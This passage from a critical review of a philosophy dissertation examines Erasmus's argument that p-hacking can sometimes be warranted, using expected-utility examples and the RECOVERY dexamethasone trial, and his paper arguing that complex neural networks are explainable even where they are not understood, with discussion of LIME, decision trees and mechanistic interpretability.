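Erasmus calls the standard view the "prevalent position": researchers should never p-hack, because it makes positive results more likely to be false, and false positives have worse consequences than true ones. He sets this out with expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For the heart drug he gives a true positive a value of 100, a false positive 25, and any negative result 50, since other cholesterol drugs exist. The comparison is then:

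- Without p-hacking: (0.64 × 100) + (0.36 × 25) = 73
- With p-hacking: (0.13 × 100) + (0.87 × 25) = 34.75

Both sums cover only cases where the researcher gets a positive result. They leave out the useless drugs she correctly rejects and the working drugs she misses, and catching those missed drugs is the main benefit anyone could claim for p-hacking. If all four outcomes are included, and the p-hacker again has perfect power, the totals are about 53 for honest testing and 41 for p-hacking, so honest testing still does better, but by a much smaller margin.

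Erasmus makes a related point against the prevalent position. Its two premises can both be true while p-hacking is still the better choice, because missing a true effect may be very costly. He offers an invented case in which a true positive is worth 100, a false positive −10, a true negative 10 and a missed effect −100:

| Outcome | Value | Probability with p-hacking | Probability without |
|---|---|---|---|
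| True positive | 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| False positive | −10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| True negative | 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Missed effect | −100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Expected utility | | 10 | 1 |

The example proves the logical point, but its numbers are unusual. Half of the hypotheses are true, and honest testing gives a positive result for 40% of the false ones, when the conventional rate is 5%. With that rate reduced to 5%, p-hacking still comes out ahead, by 10 to 4.5. If only one hypothesis in ten is true, as in the earlier calculation, honest testing comes out ahead, by 8.1 to 2. So the case for p-hacking depends heavily on whether the researcher had good reason to expect an effect before looking at the data.

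### Background knowledge and inductive risk

Erasmus does think such reasons can justify an analytic choice. Suppose the heart drug seems to work best on cholesterol, and its chemical structure resembles that of drugs already known to lower cholesterol. Collecting more cholesterol data is then more reasonable than it would be based on the numbers alone. In the formula, this background knowledge raises π. If half of such hypotheses are true instead of a tenth, the FPRP after heavy p-hacking falls from 87% to 43%. With honest testing, it would be only 6%, so background knowledge makes the hypothesis more credible but doesn't make p-hacking a better way to test it.

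His general description of a justified choice has another difficulty. The researcher picks her test using both the data and her background knowledge, but "had different data been observed, no other test would have been performed". If she would have run the same test whatever she saw, her false-positive rate stays at 5%. The description therefore justifies a well-founded analysis that nobody wrote down in advance, but not trying several analyses and choosing one for its result.

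His other argument uses inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide how much evidence is enough. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions earlier in research, such as how to characterise data, and Erasmus extends it to researcher degrees of freedom. In a sudden pandemic with no effective treatment, overlooking a drug that works could lead to many deaths, so researchers may have reason to tolerate more false positives while they search for a treatment.

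He illustrates this with RECOVERY, a British trial that tested existing drugs, including the steroid dexamethasone, as treatments for COVID-19. Its researchers analysed at least four sets of patients and did not adjust the p-values for multiple testing. Dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators or oxygen, but showed no benefit for those who needed neither. The World Health Organization strongly recommended it for severe cases, based on evidence it rated as moderate-certainty. Erasmus concedes that this may not be a clear-cut case of p-hacking.

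The dexamethasone trial is hardly a case of p-hacking. *The Rheumatology Drugs for COVID-19 Management*, a review of treatments, reports that 21.6% of patients assigned to dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 24.6% of those assigned to usual care. The p-value was below 0.001, so the result would survive even a strict correction for four analyses, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125. The main finding did not depend on searching subgroups. As a safeguard against opportunistic analysis, an independent committee assessed the interim results, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*. The episode does support Rudner's original point, because the WHO accepted less certainty than usual when lives were at stake and the drug was cheap and familiar.

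P-hacking could also slow an urgent search. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, honest testing yields 125 positive results for further study. Heavy p-hacking with perfect power yields 646, and only 20 of the additional 521 are real. That is about 26 more follow-up studies for each extra treatment found, at a time when hospitals have few staff and patients to spare for trials. A researcher who wants to miss fewer drugs could instead announce a looser threshold in advance, such as 0.10, so that everyone would know how much extra risk she had accepted.

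### Whether open exploration would do as well

Erasmus says p-hacking is valuable for discovery, not for establishing that a hypothesis is true, and he expects others to examine the results further. The statistician Andrew Gelman had already proposed a similar division, with a free exploratory stage followed by a confirmatory one. If the purpose is to produce leads, a researcher can report all her analyses and say which ones she planned. Others then get the same leads and also learn how many analyses she ran to find them. PRISM's subgroup result was useful in this way because readers could see the small overall effect beside the larger effect in the subgroup, and the Cochrane reviewers could conclude that the treatment "may" help some women.

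Hitzig and Stegenga put little weight on the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis, because an analysis meant as exploration sometimes provides strong confirmation. But open reporting doesn't depend on those labels. Hitzig and Stegenga recommend flexible plans, which let researchers depart from what they registered if they disclose the change. Their model is a study of a governance programme in Sierra Leone by the economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel. The economists listed three hypotheses before the programme began, added eight after it ended but before analysing the data, and added a twelfth while writing the article. They told readers when they had added each one. Hitzig and Stegenga acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could use such a plan to look transparent while hiding other analyses.

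Erasmus's definition of p-hacking includes openly reported analyses, so he can accept all of this and still say that p-hacking is sometimes warranted. His thesis is then compatible with most of what reformers recommend, and less provocative than it first sounds. Hidden p-hacking would need a separate defence. Its one advantage is that doctors and regulators might act on a result they would have dismissed if they had known about the failed analyses. But the researcher has then decided for them how much risk to accept, and inductive risk gives them a reason to want to make that decision themselves.

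## Explaining and interpreting neural networks

Erasmus argues in the dissertation that when a neural network helps to predict whether a treatment will work, both doctors and patients have reason to ask how it arrived at the prediction. The final chapter is a lightly revised version of an earlier paper on this question, *What is Interpretability?* (2020), with one section added. In that paper, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher challenge the belief that a network must become less explainable as it becomes more accurate.

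The belief leads to an odd result. Difficult medical problems tend to need complex networks, and many writers assume that complex networks are harder to explain. If doctors also need an explanation before they can judge whether a system is trustworthy, they can't assess the most accurate systems, although accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. Some writers respond by recommending simpler models, and others by developing new explanation techniques. Erasmus and colleagues instead deny that complexity makes a network less explainable. Their argument runs as follows:

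1. A phenomenon is explainable if it has an explanation of a kind that philosophers of science recognise.
2. Four familiar accounts of explanation apply to neural networks.
3. Adding complexity to an explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. This is the indefeasibility thesis.
4. Even very complex networks are therefore explainable.
5. Understanding requires an explanation, but it also depends on the user, and complexity can destroy it.
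6. The real problem is therefore understanding, and the remedy is to turn explanations that users can't understand into ones they can.

### Four accounts applied to one classifier

An explanation has an explanandum, the thing to be explained, and an explanans, which is what someone offers to explain it. The four accounts differ over what the explanans contains and how it connects to the explanandum. Carl Hempel developed the first two, the earlier one with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. Wesley Salmon proposed the third in 1984, and several philosophers of biology developed the fourth from the 1990s on.

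| Account | What explains | Example | Applied to a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A law and particular facts that together entail the outcome | A steel ball moves because magnets attract ferrous metals and a magnet is near | The weights and the input entail the output |
| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law and facts that make the outcome probable | A mutated BRCA1 gene makes a patient's breast cancer more likely | The training procedure and data make accurate outputs probable |
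| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and their interactions | Two sound waves, one inverted, cancel each other | Signals pass between nodes and layers |
| New mechanist | Organised parts and their activities | Ribosomes and other molecules build a protein | Nodes and layers turn an input into a classification |

Erasmus and colleagues apply all four to a system that rates the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, on mammograms. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained the system on 41,479 images and tested it on 8,977. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time on a four-category scale (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense), and 87% of the time when classifying tissue only as dense or not dense. In clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

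The system is a ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers. The first 17 look for patterns in small overlapping parts of the image, and the last combines the results. A deductive-nomological explanation of one classification would go like this:

1. List the numbers that represent the image.
2. State how the nodes are connected, the weight on every connection, and how each node calculates its output.
3. Work through the layers until the last one gives a probability for each category. Suppose these are 0.05 for fatty, 0.15 for scattered, 0.62 for heterogeneous and 0.18 for dense.
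4. Apply the rule that the system chooses the most probable category. It follows that the system classifies the tissue as heterogeneous.

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the full deduction would fill thousands of pages, but it would still be a valid argument from true premises. Erasmus and colleagues also include the image's output value among the premises, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the deduction doesn't need that premise. The deduction explains why the system gave this label but doesn't show whether the label is correct.

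Hempel's account also requires the deduction to depend on a law of nature, or at least a law-like statement. Erasmus and colleagues count the way the weights produce the output as law-like. This is partly right, because the weights determine what the system would do with any image, including images it will never receive, and philosophers usually expect a law to support such "what if" claims. But the weights belong to one artefact, and an engineer could change them by retraining it.

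It would be more natural to treat the weights as particular facts, like the position of the magnet. The general premises would then be the rules by which any network of this design calculates. But these rules are mathematical, so the argument looks less like one of Hempel's explanations and more like a calculation plus the fact that a computer carried it out. The paper's conclusion does not depend on Hempel's account, because one suitable account is enough to make a network explainable, and the new mechanist account needs no laws.

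### Does complexity ever defeat an explanation?

The case for the indefeasibility thesis is simple for deductive explanations. If an outcome follows from a law L and some facts, and several more detailed laws together entail L, then the outcome also follows from the detailed laws and the same facts. The longer argument may be tedious, but it is still a deduction. A similar argument applies to mechanistic explanations, because a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

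Statistical explanations pose a bigger problem. Erasmus and colleagues write that a BRCA1 mutation can explain a patient's cancer because it makes cancer more probable, and that it could not do so if the probability were lower. But they later say that when adding a relevant fact lowers the probability of an outcome, the outcome may be "explained with low probability", which makes the explanation worse but does not make the outcome less explainable. Erasmus repeats both claims in the dissertation.

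The two remarks conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average woman has a 12% risk of breast cancer, that the mutation raises this to 60%, and that preventive surgery cuts a carrier's risk to 5%. A carrier has the surgery and develops cancer anyway. The mutation alone seemed to explain her illness. But with the surgery included, her risk was only 5%, lower than the average woman's, so by the earlier remark the fuller account can't explain the cancer. Adding a detail has made the explanation fail, which is impossible according to the thesis.

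The best response is to give up the earlier remark. Salmon argued in 1971 that a statistical explanation should list the factors that affect the probability of an outcome, whether that probability is high or low. The mutation still belongs on the list if a non-carrier who had the same surgery would have had an even lower risk. This saves the thesis but departs from Hempel's account, which required a high probability. Either way, the problem does little damage to the argument about networks, because Erasmus and colleagues use the statistical account only for a network's overall accuracy and can explain single outputs by deduction.

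### Explaining without understanding

Drawing on recent philosophy of understanding, Erasmus and colleagues claim that a person must have an explanation of a phenomenon to understand it, but that having one is not enough. Henk de Regt, for example, requires an intelligible theory, meaning one whose typical consequences a scientist can recognise without exact calculation. The list of weights fails this test because exact calculation is the only way to get anything from it. Other philosophers speak of "grasping" an explanation. On either view, an engineer may understand something that a radiologist does not.

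Some philosophers think an explanation has to suit its audience, so an incomprehensible list of weights would not count as one. Erasmus and colleagues reply that their own view lets people choose whichever account suits their purpose, and that separating explanation from understanding clears up confusion about AI. These benefits are a good reason to adopt their vocabulary, but they don't show that their opponents are wrong about explanation.

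Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a position between the two. Räz denies that citing the whole model, its training and all its data would explain why it produced a given output, because nobody could grasp such an answer. On this view, an explanation must be true to the facts, at least to some extent, and people with suitable training or guidance must be able to follow it. Räz adds that showing that an argument fits the deductive-nomological pattern is "not useful per se", since some arguments that fit are poor explanations. Erasmus and colleagues accept that some are poor, and allow that a deduction about why salt dissolves remains valid when one adds the irrelevant claim that somebody put a hex on it.

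Much of this disagreement is about the word "explanation". Both sides agree that a full description of a network exists and that nobody can understand the network by reading it. Someone who sides with Räz must reject the conclusion that complex networks are already explainable, but can still agree that the problem is a lack of understanding.

### Interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues hold that an interpretation must show how the new, more understandable explanation relates to the old one. They classify interpretations by three contrasts.

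A total interpretation changes every part of the original explanation, including what it explains. Suppose an explanation says that a variable *v* matters to the classification of breast tissue, and someone learns that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing *v* with that description throughout gives a total interpretation. A partial interpretation leaves some parts unchanged. It might explain the same output from different premises, or replace a very long deduction with a shorter one.

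An explanation is local relative to another if it covers only some of the other's cases. For example, a network might learn to output the absolute value of a number, so that both −1 and 1 give 1. The global explanation uses the function h(x) = |x|. A local explanation for someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler f(x) = x. Erasmus and colleagues leave −1 in the local explanation's list of inputs, where f(x) = x would wrongly give −1. The restriction to positive numbers therefore has to be part of the explanation, and a user who forgets it will get negative inputs wrong.

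**Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. The popular method LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input. To approximate a whole network, researchers can record its outputs for many inputs and train a decision tree, a branching series of questions, to reproduce them. The tree usually has to be very large to be accurate, which makes it harder to follow. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the network's structure and puts it in a more familiar form.

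Approximating a network with a simpler function conflicts with the paper's own requirement that a deductive explanation be a sound argument. A sound argument has true premises, and the simpler function describes the network falsely wherever their outputs differ. Stating the size of the error solves this. Suppose a simple model gives a mammogram a 0.8 probability of being dense, and researchers know that for similar images its output is always within 0.1 of the network's. The network's probability must then be at least 0.7, so if the cut-off is 0.5, the network classifies the tissue as dense. Many users of these methods don't have such a guarantee, so they have at best a useful guess about the explanation.

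Erasmus and colleagues also suggest that a decision tree that matches a network closely enough is isomorphic to it rather than an approximation of it. But two procedures can give the same outputs by different steps. For example, one can find |x| by taking the larger of x and −x, or by squaring x and taking the square root. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A decision tree trained on a network's outputs is fitted only for behavioural faithfulness.

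The definition does not specify what makes one explanation more understandable than another. Erasmus and colleagues say that this is a question for the social sciences, and that until it is answered, nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded. They cite experiments in which people did well with short lists of rules and simple linear models, but warn against assuming that only simple models can be understandable.

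### What doctors and regulators ask for

A regulator who asks for an explainable system is unlikely to accept 11 million weights as an explanation. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, under which a human overseer of a high-risk system should "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of it and be able to spot anomalies. Erasmus and colleagues read most calls for explainability as demands for understanding of this kind. They say that if trust required only explainability, there would be no cause for worry. The proposal also required understanding, so their fourth step does little to satisfy it, and interpretation is needed to meet the requirement.

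Local interpretations may not be enough either. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. A method that highlights influential parts of the image would highlight the label, but would not show why the model relied on it. Researchers found the reason by looking inside the model, where some units responded to both pictures and written words. This also helped them predict how CLIP would classify other labelled objects, and an overseer needs that sort of knowledge.

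Erasmus raises a similar worry in the section he added to the dissertation. Engineers built rockets from existing knowledge, whereas a network finds its own patterns in the data. An interpretation may show *that* certain values in a mammogram affected the result but not *why*, and a doctor needs to know why to judge the result and tell the patient something useful. Erasmus answers that it may be possible to get from "that" to "why", for instance by translating the values into the regions of the image they came from. He leaves the details for later work.

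His answer works better for tissue density than for harder tasks. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, so a radiologist who sees the system highlight a white region can work out the reason for its output herself. If a system predicted from a normal-looking scan that a patient would develop cancer in five years, similar highlighting would show the radiologist where to look, but she might not understand what she saw there.

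### Prasetya's objection

Yunus Prasetya objected that the paper had left out Philip Kitcher's unificationism, an influential account of explanation on which the indefeasibility thesis is false. Unificationism holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's theory, for example, covers falling apples and orbiting planets with the same pattern. As Erasmus and Brunet report the objection, a huge description of one network may help to derive only that network's outputs. A unificationist may have to reject such a description because it makes the stock of arguments more complicated while explaining very little.

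Erasmus and Brunet concede that such a description can reduce unification, but say that the derivation is still an explanation from a less unified set. A committed unificationist has good reason to reject this, because Kitcher used the *best* unified set to rule out bad derivations, including the one about hexed salt. If derivations from less unified sets also count as explanations, his account no longer excludes the bad ones.

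Their stronger reply is that unification is a feature of whole theories, and that AI research has plenty of it. Researchers use gradient descent, a method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, to train many different networks, and the ResNet-18 design can sort images into 1,000 categories. Erasmus and Brunet could have taken this further. Kitcher's patterns contain blanks for the details of each case, such as the masses of the planets in a Newtonian explanation. Someone explaining a network could use one general pattern, "these inputs and weights give this output", and fill in the weights. A larger network would have more weights to fill in, but the same pattern would still apply.

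Erasmus and Brunet also accept Prasetya's suggestion that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable instead of whether they are. This makes the original conclusion more modest, since a network can be explainable in Hempel's sense but not in the sense a doctor has in mind.

### The paper and mechanistic interpretability

Philosophers still disagree about what interpretability is. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz 2022) lists four tasks for philosophers, one of which is to clarify the notion. Räz doubts that a single definition will cover every case.

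Many researchers have turned to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to discover the procedures a network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the 2020 paper in a footnote as one of six works that give an overview of "classical (pre-Mechanistic) Interpretability". The label seems reasonable even though the paper applies the new mechanist account to networks, because the parts in its mechanistic explanation are the nodes and layers that engineers specified in advance. Erasmus and colleagues mention that there may be higher-level mechanisms that are easier to understand, but they don't look for any. The techniques they discuss most, such as LIME and decision trees, approximate a network's outputs.

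Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Erasmus and colleagues that someone can know every weight in a network and still not understand it, but they think a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. Erasmus and colleagues had considered the related idea that explanations are things in the world rather than descriptions that people give. They set it aside because it would make every network explainable simply by existing, which is not what people who call for explainable AI want.

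Their definition of interpretation nevertheless fits some of the newer work well. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a group of units that detects curves. The group involves about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences. Early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. The researchers then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. In the 2020 paper's terms, this description is a partial interpretation because it explains the same outputs as the list of weights but from premises people can follow. The rebuilt version also let the researchers check their account of the steps inside the network, which a decision tree trained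 only on the network's outputs does not allow.
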